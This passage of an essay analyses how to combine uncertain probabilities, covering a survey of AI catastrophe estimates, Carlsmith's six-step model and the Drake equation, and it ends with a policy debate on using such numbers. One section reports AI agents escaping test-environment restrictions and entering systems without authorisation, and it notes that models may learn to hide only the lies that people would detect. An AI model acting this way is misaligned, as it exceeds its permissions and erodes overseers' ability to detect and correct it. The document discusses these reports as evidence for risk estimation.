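Bates presented the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but the 18.7 per cent comes from averaging before multiplying and the 1.6 per cent from averaging afterwards. This kind of average gives extra weight to answers very close to 0 or 100 per cent. It raised the averages behind the 18.7 per cent because most answers to the separate steps were high, and it lowered the final figure to 1.6 per cent because most of the products were low. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes almost no difference.

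A commenter pointed out that the essay's own chart rules out 1.6 per cent as the chance of a catastrophe. If 7.6 per cent of possible worlds have a risk of at least 35 per cent, those worlds alone contribute

0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points,

before anyone counts the other 92.4 per cent.

Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his argument was about the distribution. That fairly describes most of the essay, but its headline figure is 1.6 per cent. The choice of average also determined whether the result was a major change for the Future Fund, because 9.65 per cent is inside its range of 7 to 35 per cent and 1.6 per cent is far below it.

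### When each average is right

The geometric mean of odds has a good record at combining forecasts from different people, with a small but fairly consistent advantage over the arithmetic mean. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods using 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about world politics, and found that the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. A later check covered about 850 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. When all forecasts counted equally, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138.

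One reason to use the geometric mean of odds is that extreme forecasts can contain information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10 per cent chance and an insider gives it one in a thousand. If the insider says one in ten thousand instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds, converted to a probability, falls from 1.04 per cent to 0.33 per cent. The average should respond to the insider's confidence if there is a good reason for it.

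The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric method, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of odds. Its central case is someone who has several models, believes that one of them is roughly right, and can't tell which. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is then correct, for the same reason as in the coin game. It is also safer when a source is unreliable, because a probability can't go below zero, which limits how far one careless answer can lower the mean. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit, so an answer like one in a trillion can lower it drastically, and an even smaller one can lower it further.

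The post also shows that the geometric method can produce probabilities that don't add up. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.5 per cent. One could scale the three figures up to total 100 per cent, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

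Neither method works without some knowledge of where the estimates came from. One reply to the post gives the example of nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, and at that probability a ticket would be an excellent investment. Another reply uses the same numbers in a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the sequence's length and say one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

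The geometric method does not suit Bates's runs. He describes them as worlds we might be living in, and only one of those can be real, which calls for the arithmetic mean. Nor can the runs be treated as anyone's forecasts, because each mixes answers from up to six people. The evidence from forecasting contests concerns real people's final judgements. The geometric mean of odds for the survey respondents' own final judgements is 23.2 per cent. Bates said that almost every respondent put the total risk above 1.6 per cent, so 1.6 per cent doesn't describe what the group believed either.

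In the table, the same kind of average gives 23.2 per cent for the totals respondents stated directly, but 2.3 per cent for the products of their own steps. At least some respondents must have given probabilities for the steps that multiply to far less than the total they stated. They may not have conditioned the later steps enough on the earlier ones, or they may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the list leaves out.

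### Answers that rise and fall together

The rule about the mean of a product requires the factors to be independent. If they are not, the mean of the product of two factors x and y is

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive when high values of x tend to occur with high values of y. In the two-step example, suppose both are 20 per cent or both are 80. The product is then either 4 or 64 per cent, and its mean is 34 per cent instead of 25. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 16 per cent.

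Each of Carlsmith's six steps is already conditional on the earlier ones, so one person's answers can be multiplied safely. But even with conditional steps, the calculation can go wrong when it combines answers from people who see the world differently.

The essay's commenters illustrated this with two imaginary respondents who seem equally credible. One gives each of the six steps 10 per cent, for an overall probability of one in a million, and the other gives each step 99 per cent, for an overall probability of 94 per cent.

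| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two totals | 47% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two totals | 0.4% |
| Mix the answers as Bates did, then take the geometric mean of odds | 0.1% |

If one of the two people is right about AI in general, the answer is 47 per cent. The 2.6 per cent figure assumes that the optimist could easily be right about some steps and the pessimist about the others, as if a separate coin toss decided each step. But someone who is optimistic about every step probably has a general reason, such as a belief that AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Bates thought 0.4 per cent was the better summary, because an arithmetic mean treats one in a million as hardly different from 1 per cent. It does, but changing the optimist's estimate from one to the other would move the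 mean by no more than half a percentage point, and the pessimist's 94 per cent would account for nearly all of the risk in either case.

The real respondents were less extreme, but their answers were still correlated. Averaging each person's own product gives 17.3 per cent, while mixing people's answers gives 9.65 per cent, so mixing cut the estimated risk by almost half. Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to his method, but he did not think an error of about 50 per cent mattered much when the uncertainty covered orders of magnitude. It could have mattered to the Future Fund, whose own estimate of 15 per cent lies between the two figures.

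Bates also published a table of correlations between the steps and considered them mild. A commenter objected that he should have used the logarithms of the answers, because in a product the difference between 1 and 10 per cent matters as much as the difference between 10 and 100. Bates's count of very low answers supports this concern. Five people gave one answer below 10 per cent, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, so three people gave ten of the 19 low answers. If those 19 answers had been scattered at random among 42 people, probably nobody would have had three or more.

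Mixing spread the low answers of a few consistent optimists across many runs that otherwise used other people's answers, and so lowered the results of those runs. Only 24 per cent of the respondents gave any answer below 10 per cent, but if everyone answered all six questions, at least 37 per cent of the mixed runs should contain one.

Another commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, which forecasting groups sometimes discard. Bates removed the top and bottom 10 per cent of answers for each step and reran the simulation. The headline estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent, because the low answers had been affecting it far more than the high ones. Bates did not know whether discarding the extreme answers was justified, and it may not be, since the optimists could be right. Still, the estimate depends heavily on a few people, as removing a fifth of the answers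 quadrupled it.

Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If people give consistently high or low answers because of temperament or a repeated misunderstanding of the questions, mixing their answers may remove some of the error. But mixing removes real information if their answers are consistent because the steps share a cause. Most of the explanations people give, such as very rapid progress in AI or incompetent institutions, would affect several steps at once, so 17.3 per cent is a better summary of the answers than 9.65 per cent.

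### An interactive version of Carlsmith's model

Bates expected the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project to produce better numbers than his own. The project has since put an interactive version of Carlsmith's estimate online. Its builders had previously made an interactive version of the 2018 galaxy model. Users can enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's original six steps or choose those of his reviewers, then widen each probability into a distribution and see how the total changes.

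To represent disagreement, the model fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the reviewers' odds for each step. With the curves centred on the reviewers' median answers, the model gives a 10 per cent chance that the total risk is above 17 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 27 per cent. The builders describe these as the shares of experts who would give such high totals. That reading is doubtful because the model draws each step independently and so mixes different people's views, as Bates did. If the reviewers' answers are correlated across steps, very high and very low totals will be more common than the model shows.

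The effect of uncertainty is clearest when it is added gradually to Carlsmith's own values. The median risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean drops only slightly. The mean drops because the builders kept the median of each step fixed, and widening a curve of this kind pulls its mean towards 50 per cent. When they fixed the means instead, the mean of the product stayed level.

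The builders discuss an apparent paradox, which is that the falling median seems to imply that people are safer the less they know about AI. Reversing the list of steps shows why that inference is wrong. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 25 or 95 per cent, the mean is 60 per cent per step.

| | If catastrophe needs all six | If survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk of catastrophe | 4.7% | 95.3% |
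| Median risk of catastrophe | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Adding uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first column and raises it in the second, but leaves both means the same as when every step was exactly 60 per cent. Someone who applied Bates's method to a survey based on Nate Soares's list of things that must go right could therefore conclude that we probably live in a very dangerous world.

The model also lets users combine the six steps with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster have failed and how rarely forecasts about new technology come true. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended giving these considerations as much weight as the steps. Choosing the weights is a further judgement that affects the total.

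### When the spread should change a decision

A distribution does not change the mean, but it can matter a great deal to someone who can learn more before acting. Bates compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10 per cent a year. A builder then mentions that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50 per cent risk and all others have a 1 per cent risk. For the average to be 10 per cent, about 18 per cent of the houses must have the bad wiring.

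Suppose a fire would cost $100,000 and rewiring the house would cost $8,000. Over one year, an owner who knows only the average faces an expected loss of $10,000, so rewiring is worthwhile. If an inspector can identify the wiring, the owner needs to pay for rewiring only in the bad houses and can accept the 1 per cent risk in the others. The expected cost is then

0.18 × $8,000 + 0.82 × 0.01 × $100,000 ≈ $2,300.

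An inspection would be worth up to about $5,700. If every house had a risk of exactly 10 per cent, it would be worth nothing, even though the average risk would be the same. This is the sound version of Bates's argument for research into which kind of world we live in. It holds only if the research can determine which kind it is and people would act differently after seeing the result.

The spread also matters when the same unknown risk applies repeatedly. If every house has a 10 per cent risk of fire each year, the chance of at least one fire in five years is 41 per cent. In the neighbourhood with two kinds of wiring, it is only 22 per cent for a house chosen at random, because most houses have very little risk in any year. Bates noted that his model assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If there were ten, and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance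 of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent. If they all shared a risk that was either 50 or 1 per cent, as with the wiring, it would be 26 per cent. Uncertainty does lower the probability of catastrophe here, for much the same reason that it raises the chance of an empty galaxy. In both cases, the final probability is not proportional to the uncertain quantity.

The benefit of safety work can depend on the spread too. Suppose a research programme halves the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 50 per cent, the programme lowers it to 33, a reduction of 17 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 99 per cent, the average is still 50, but the programme lowers the 1 to 0.5 and the 99 to 98, an average reduction of less than one point. A funder who used only the mean would overestimate the programme's benefit by a factor of more than twenty.

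A funder needs the right distribution to use any of these arguments, and a survey of opinions may not supply it. Two people can both answer 50 per cent for different reasons. One thinks the outcome depends on luck in 2040 and that nothing before then will reveal it. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or almost impossible, and that research could soon show which. Bates's survey records the same number for both, but only the second person's view gives a reason to pay for the research.

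A wide spread of answers also leaves it unclear whether action can help. Suppose three-quarters of experts are nearly certain that safe AI will be much harder to build than dangerous AI, and the other quarter are nearly certain that it won't. The difficulty may be a fixed fact about the technology, in which case extra effort might achieve little whichever group is right. But it may depend on who builds the systems. Well-funded companies might find safety manageable, while smaller groups without specialist staff would not. In that case, rules about who may build AGI could determine which group's prediction comes true, and the same survey results would be a reason to act.

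## Revising the factors when evidence arrives

Someone who has put a distribution on every factor still has to revise those distributions as evidence comes in. Some evidence concerns a single factor, as when astronomers count planets, and some concerns only the product, N. Detecting no other civilizations, for example, suggests that N is small but doesn't show which factor makes it small.

### The least certain factor moves most

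A shopper buying bread and cheese knows the price of the bread to within a few pence but the price of the cheese only roughly. If the bill comes to £3 more than expected, the shopper will put almost all of the difference down to the cheese. The same reasoning works for a product of factors, because multiplying becomes adding on a logarithmic scale.

There is an exact rule if the factors are independent and the uncertainty about each is a bell curve on that scale. When someone learns the value of the product, each factor's share of the revision is

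share = σ² ÷ (the sum of σ² for all the factors),

where σ is the factor's standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Take two factors with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If the product turns out to be 10 orders of magnitude smaller than expected, the first factor should come down by 9 and the second by 1. The first is only three times as uncertain, but squaring gives it nine-tenths of the revision.

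In the 2018 model of the galaxy, the standard deviation is about 29 orders of magnitude for fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and 2.3 for L, the number of years a civilization stays detectable. If each factor absorbs a share of any revision to N in proportion to its variance, L should absorb less than 1 per cent. This rule is only a rough guide here, because the distributions are not bell curves and an empty sky doesn't give the exact value of N.

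### What an empty sky does to fl and L

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used Bayes' rule to revise their distributions. They multiplied the probability of each value of N by the chance that astronomers would have seen nothing if that value were right, then rescaled the results to total 100 per cent. They did this separately for four observations.

| Observation | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance of being alone in the observable universe | Median fl | Median L, in years |
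|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No civilization has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

Searches of nearby stars make little difference because they cover so little of the galaxy. Even if the galaxy held a million civilizations, a search of 1,000 stars would have about a one in 300 chance of finding one. The fourth row uses a survey of 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and his co-authors assumed a 50 per cent chance that engineering on the scale of a galaxy is possible, so values of N that imply a crowded universe keep at least half their weight.

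The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, because even one early civilization that spread should have reached us by now. The paper's printed formula includes a second term that would keep the chance of seeing no settlers above two-thirds, however many civilizations had arisen. With that term, the result in the second column could not exceed about 62 per cent, so the published 99.6 per cent was probably calculated without it.

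The calculation also assumes that astronomers would have noticed settlers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that astronomers would have missed them however many there were, the 99.6 per cent falls to about 90 per cent.

Across the four observations, the median of fl falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median of L falls by a factor of 2 at most. The figures for fl exaggerate the effect of the evidence. In the original distribution, life begins on nearly every suitable planet or on almost none, and the median lies between these extremes, where there is little probability. Less than 1 per cent of the probability lies between 0.64 and 0.09, so removing a little from the upper end can move the median from 0.64 to 0.09. Ruling out the whole upper half of the distribution would lower the median by about 34 orders of magnitude. Most of the factor of 10³⁷ therefore reflects the width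 of the original distribution.

### Whether the silence is bad news for humanity

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, must stop almost all dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads across the stars. Humans may already have passed the hardest part, for example if life rarely begins, but if the filter lies ahead, nearly all civilizations at our stage fail and ours probably will too.

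Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the filter is probably in the past. Because fl is far less certain than L, nearly all of the revision applies to fl, and the empty sky is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. They add that a future filter would have to stop almost every civilization, since a crowded galaxy would still have plenty left if 99 per cent destroyed themselves.

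Sandberg warns in a Q&A, also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that this does not mean humanity is safe. The model started with a one in eight chance that civilizations stay detectable for less than 1,000 years on average. The absence of settlers barely changes that chance.

L drops out of the settlement calculation because the calculation depends on how many civilizations have ever appeared, which in turn depends on N divided by L. The calculation also assumes that every civilization counted in N would go on to settle the galaxy. If many destroy themselves or stay at home, the model needs another factor for the fraction that spread, and that factor would include any filter in humanity's future. Someone as uncertain about that fraction as about fl would have to split the revision between the two. The paper allows for something similar when it says that its conclusion could change if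 fc, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, were radically uncertain.

The conclusion would also fail if scientists learned enough about the early factors to reduce their combined uncertainty below about seven orders of magnitude. If they found that life begins on nearly every suitable planet, and the other ranges in the model stayed the same, a lower estimate of L would account for about three-quarters of any reduction in N. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has hoped that Mars is lifeless. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) extends his reasoning, arguing that finding alien life would be worse news the closer that life was to human civilization in its development, because it would rule out more of the early obstacles.

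Microbes on Mars would settle only the first biological factor, fl, and only if they had arisen separately from life on Earth. The 2018 model gives fi, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, a range of three orders of magnitude. Sandberg describes that range as a simple illustration and thinks the real uncertainty may be closer to a hundred orders of magnitude. If so, fi would replace fl as the least certain factor, and finding such microbes would be much less worrying. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the Great Filter argument on different grounds, questioning whether the evolution of intelligence required a series of very improbable steps.

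All of this assumes that the factors are independent. Verendel and Häggström showed that if they are correlated, discovering microbes can be good news. They supposed that about 10²² planets in the observable universe could support life. If the chances of simple life, of a civilization like ours and of a civilization visible everywhere are always equal, an empty universe implies that each is below about one in 20 million. The silence would then be very bad news for humanity, but they considered perfect correlation too extreme. Sandberg and colleagues tested two causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize many planets at once, and found a modest effect.

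### Sixty years of planet hunting

Astronomers have learned the most about fp, the fraction of stars with planets. The Green Bank participants put it between 0.2 and 0.5, and it is now known to be close to 1. Using 1 with their other values raises the lowest estimate of N from 20 to 100 and the highest from 50 million to 100 million, so the highest is still a million times the lowest.

The evidence on ne, the number of habitable planets per system, is harder to interpret. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) compares published estimates of how many rocky planets orbit at a suitable distance from Sun-like stars. The estimates span two orders of magnitude, a wider range than the 1 to 5 that the Green Bank participants guessed for ne in 1961. Astronomers still know more now than they did then.

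NASA designed the Kepler telescope to measure this number, but it narrowly failed to do so. The team counted a planet as detected only after it had crossed in front of its star three times. Kepler watched the same stars for 1,420 days, so it could not detect any planet that took more than 710 days to complete an orbit. Most Sun-like stars also turned out to vary in brightness more than the Sun, which made small planets harder to detect. Temperature changes and a fault in the electronics produced false signals that repeated about every 372 days, close to the length of an Earth year. Simulations suggested that eight years of observation would overcome these problems, but in 2013 the telescope could no longer point steadily at its original stars.

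Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), for example, fits its models to planets with orbits of up to 100 days, then extends them to orbits of 363 to 811 days, or 238 to 867 days under a broader definition of a suitable distance. Corrections to the data have also been large. Allowing for false signals roughly halved the estimated number of small planets on long orbits. Better measurements of the stars showed that earlier estimates for planets close to Earth's size and orbit were too high by a factor of about two.

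Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) describes how the meanings of "Earth-like", "Sun-like" and "habitable zone" have changed as scientists learned more about what makes a planet habitable. Two groups using the same data can report different numbers because they counted different things.

Even a perfect measurement would barely reduce the uncertainty in N. When the factors' uncertainties are independent, the standard deviation of N, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the factors' squared standard deviations. The table applies this formula to the 2018 model.

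| Factors known exactly | Standard deviation of N, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3 |
| Star formation, fp and ne | 29.3 |
| Star formation, fp, ne and L | 29.2 |
| fl only | 2.6 |

Knowing all the astronomical factors perfectly would lower the figure by less than 0.01. Evidence about the origin of life, such as how early it appeared on Earth, can change it far more.

### What faster progress does to the first step

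The factors in Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk are probabilities, so evidence can raise each of them to at most 100 per cent. The table shows how far his total of 5.1 per cent would rise if one step became certain and the others stayed fixed.

| Step | Carlsmith's value | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
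| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Steps 3 and 5 have the most room to rise. While there is a limit to how far a step can raise the total, evidence against any one step could reduce the total to zero, because the steps are multiplied together.

AI progress bears most directly on the first step, which requires APS systems. These are highly capable, make plans and understand the advantages of power. AI capabilities improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, and by late 2026 AI systems could do much longer pieces of work without help than in 2021, when Carlsmith chose 65 per cent. This should raise that estimate, but test scores mainly measure ability at well-defined tasks. They are less direct evidence of how well a system plans over long periods in the outside world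 or understands what it could gain from power.

Suppose, for illustration, that progress this fast is three times as likely if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 as if they won't. The odds on the first step then rise from 65:35 to 195:35, a probability of 85 per cent, and the total rises from 5.1 to 6.7 per cent. Even a much larger factor could not raise the total above 7.9 per cent, its value if the first step were certain.

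That limit applies only if the other steps stay fixed, and there are good reasons to think they wouldn't. Carlsmith's values for the later steps cover every world in which APS systems are feasible by 2070, whether they arrive in 2030 or 2069. He based his 40 per cent for step 3 partly on the view that fifty years is a lot of time for research on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time, and more years will remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

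How quickly APS systems improve after the first warnings also matters. Carlsmith argues that rapid improvement would leave people less time to learn from failures and correct them, and would turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage. But early arrival does not imply rapid improvement, since APS systems could arrive in 2030 and then improve slowly.

Early arrival could also make some steps less likely. Carlsmith points out that an AI system could take over automated factories, vehicles and weapons more easily than ones that need people to run them. A system that arrived sooner would probably have fewer automated ones to take over.

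Changes to the later steps could outweigh the change to the first. If the first step is certain, raising steps 3, 4 and 5 to 50, 75 and 50 per cent gives an overall probability of 14 per cent. Lowering them to 30, 60 and 30 per cent gives 4 per cent, less than Carlsmith's original figure.

### Unauthorized actions by AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, including getting around the restrictions of test environments and entering computer systems they were not supposed to use. In 2021, Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorized access to resources as examples of "warning shots", early failures in systems weak enough for people to correct. He thought such failures would be important evidence about how well the systems' training methods work.

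These reports bear most directly on step 3, the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. If the reports are twice as likely when step 3 is true as when it is false, they raise its probability from 40 to 57 per cent. Together with the change in the first step, this would bring the overall probability to about 10 per cent.

An estimator should be careful about using the same reports again for step 4. That step already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build (step 3), so the reports should raise its probability only if they make serious damage more likely given that assumption. Carlsmith's 65 per cent already allows for early warnings, so people's response to the warnings should change that figure more than their arrival does. The figure should fall if companies and governments react strongly and rise if they carry on as before.

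The reports are weak evidence that AI systems want power. An agent might break a rule because it misunderstood its limits, because someone set up a test badly, or because breaking the rule was the quickest way to finish its task. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats an AI system's awareness of its situation, its pursuit of power, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity as separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next.

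They are even weaker evidence about step 5. None of the incidents caused damage anywhere near a trillion dollars, and a brief intrusion does not show that a system could keep what it gained while people tried to stop it. When developers notice an agent's actions and shut it down, they show that people can control systems of that ability in that setting. This is mildly reassuring, but a more capable system might be harder to catch, and developers can report only the incidents they notice.

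For the same reason, a drop in the number of reports would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which actions people will detect, so warning shots could become rarer even if nobody had solved the problem. Training a system not to lie, for instance, may only teach it to avoid lies that people would catch. Reports might, for example, have an 80 per cent chance of becoming rare if developers had solved the problem, and a 60 per cent chance if they had not. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the problem was solved, and then saw reports become rare, should raise that probability only to 57 per cent.

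## Reporting a product of guesses and judging one

Other people can check or revise an estimate only if its author shows how they arrived at it. The table lists what an author should report along with the total.

| Item | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | What counts as the outcome, and by when | People average a risk up to 2070 with one over thousands of years |
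| Values and sources | Each value, who chose it and why | Ten authors repeat one person's guess, and it looks like agreement |
| Measured or judged | Which values come from data and which from opinion | Good data on planets make a guess about biology look sound |
| Distribution and average | The range and shape for each factor, and whether the total is a mean, a median or something else | One survey gives 1.6 per cent with a geometric average and 9.65 with an arithmetic one |
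| Correlation | Whether each value assumes the earlier steps, and which causes the steps share | The product is several times too low |
| Routes left out | Other ways to reach the outcome | Readers take a lower limit for the whole risk |
| Main source of spread | The factor whose uncertainty matters most | Readers argue about a factor that hardly affects the result |

A value counts as measured only if someone has observed the quantity the factor describes. Michael Shermer's 420-year average lifespan for historical civilizations is not a measured value of L by this standard.

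### Finding the main source of spread

The last item requires some arithmetic, which the 2018 model of the galaxy by Sandberg and colleagues can illustrate. All its factors have log-uniform distributions except fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. The variance of each log-uniform factor (the square of its standard deviation), measured in orders of magnitude, is its width squared divided by 12. The model treats the factors as independent, so on this scale the variance of the product is the sum of the factors' variances.

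| Factor | Width in orders of magnitude | Width squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗, stars formed each year | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| fp, fraction with planets | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| ne, habitable planets per system | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| fi, fraction with intelligence | 3 | 9 | 11% |
| fc, fraction detectable | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| L, years detectable | 8 | 64 | 77% |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100% |

The variance of L is 64 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.3 and the total is 83 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.9, so L accounts for 64 ÷ 83, or about 77 per cent, of the total. Its share is this large, even though L has less than half of the combined width, because variance grows with the square of the width. Halving the range for L to four orders of magnitude would reduce the standard deviation of the product from 2.6 to 1.7 orders of magnitude, while learning the other five factors exactly would reduce it only to 2.3.

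The variance of fl is about 850, which is more than 99 per cent of the total when fl is included. A reader should therefore ask about L and fl first. The range for fl reflects its authors' judgement about chemistry, and for a reader who finds it much too wide, L becomes the main source of spread. The range for L starts near the lowest published guesses. It stops at ten billion years because the galaxy is too young for a longer lifetime to add to the number of civilizations.

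This calculation can rank only the ranges an author states, so a reader should also look for doubtful values given without a range, like those in the Nottingham estimate of 36 civilizations.

The same method works for disagreement between people. Joseph Carlsmith, three of his reviewers and a group of superforecasters gave probabilities for his six steps to an AI catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, the fifth step, permanent disempowerment, accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in their answers, and the first and fourth for about a quarter each. Five sets of answers are too few to calculate these shares exactly, but they show which steps to ask about first.

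A short report of Carlsmith's 2021 estimate could cover the whole list:

> The probability that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, is about 5 per cent. This is the product of six single values, all one person's judgements. Using low values for every step gives a total of 0.1 per cent, and using high values gives 40 per cent. Each value assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but very rapid AI progress could make several steps more likely at once. Routes that skip a step might add one or two percentage points, and the total excludes people using AI to seize power. Other people's answers differ most on the fifth step.

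### Whether governments should use such numbers

Michael Crichton dismissed the Drake equation as meaningless, while Jill Tarter valued it as a way to organize ignorance. Few people outside astronomy had anything to lose if either was wrong. Estimates of AI catastrophe matter to many more people, because governments might restrict AI based on them.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They start from political legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited, and a forecaster's estimate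 of a 10 per cent risk is not an explanation unless the forecaster can justify it.

They then consider what could justify it. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an asteroid's size to how often it strikes. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which nobody has a comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure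 close to zero, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions can show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. With the usual scoring rules, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to tell which was better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. This is too strong, because checking only the lowest forecasts takes far less data. If 300 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance, the probability that none of them happened would be only 5 per cent. But they are right that skill at forecasting elections, or even rare financial crises, may not carry over to AI.

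They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Even a small overestimate could have drastic effects. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would seem to justify almost any restriction, while a 0.01 per cent chance is an expected loss of 800,000.

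The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such numbers a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a team of experts reporting that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the probabilities are very different. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 per cent chance than for a 25 per cent chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

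He rejects the objection that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has, because a probability doesn't describe how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. The number gives the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. He adds that good forecasters' precision is often real. When they say 23 per cent, the event happens closer to 23 per cent of the time than to 20.

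Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are less secure than those about elections, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a tentative opinion. He says that someone who knew nothing should put the probability that AI can destroy the world at 50 per cent, and that most people object to that figure because they do know something, such as that earlier technologies have not destroyed the world. The figure depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, since dividing it into three would give each a third. His main point, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that people who have thought about AI have opinions about how likely a catastrophe is, and that banning numbers would only make those opinions harder to compare.

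His evidence that forecasters are accurate comes from questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction is accurate. His defence of stating the number still holds, but a government that wants to act on the number needs more than that defence.

### Later replies

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object to governments using these particular p(doom) estimates, but not to companies or researchers using them. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this argument when it accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

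Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities make people accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones. A record of such forecasts would still give little evidence about who is right on Carlsmith's fifth step.

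Missing data are not evidence of a low risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction. But that line would describe present AI systems, and people worry about future ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The most damaging objection came from a reader who commented that if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, they have no firm basis for saying which way a policy would move it. Another reader noted that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a single probability of catastrophe. Companies already try to make AI systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions,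 so it is hard to define what the risk would be if nobody took precautions.

### Where the two sides disagree

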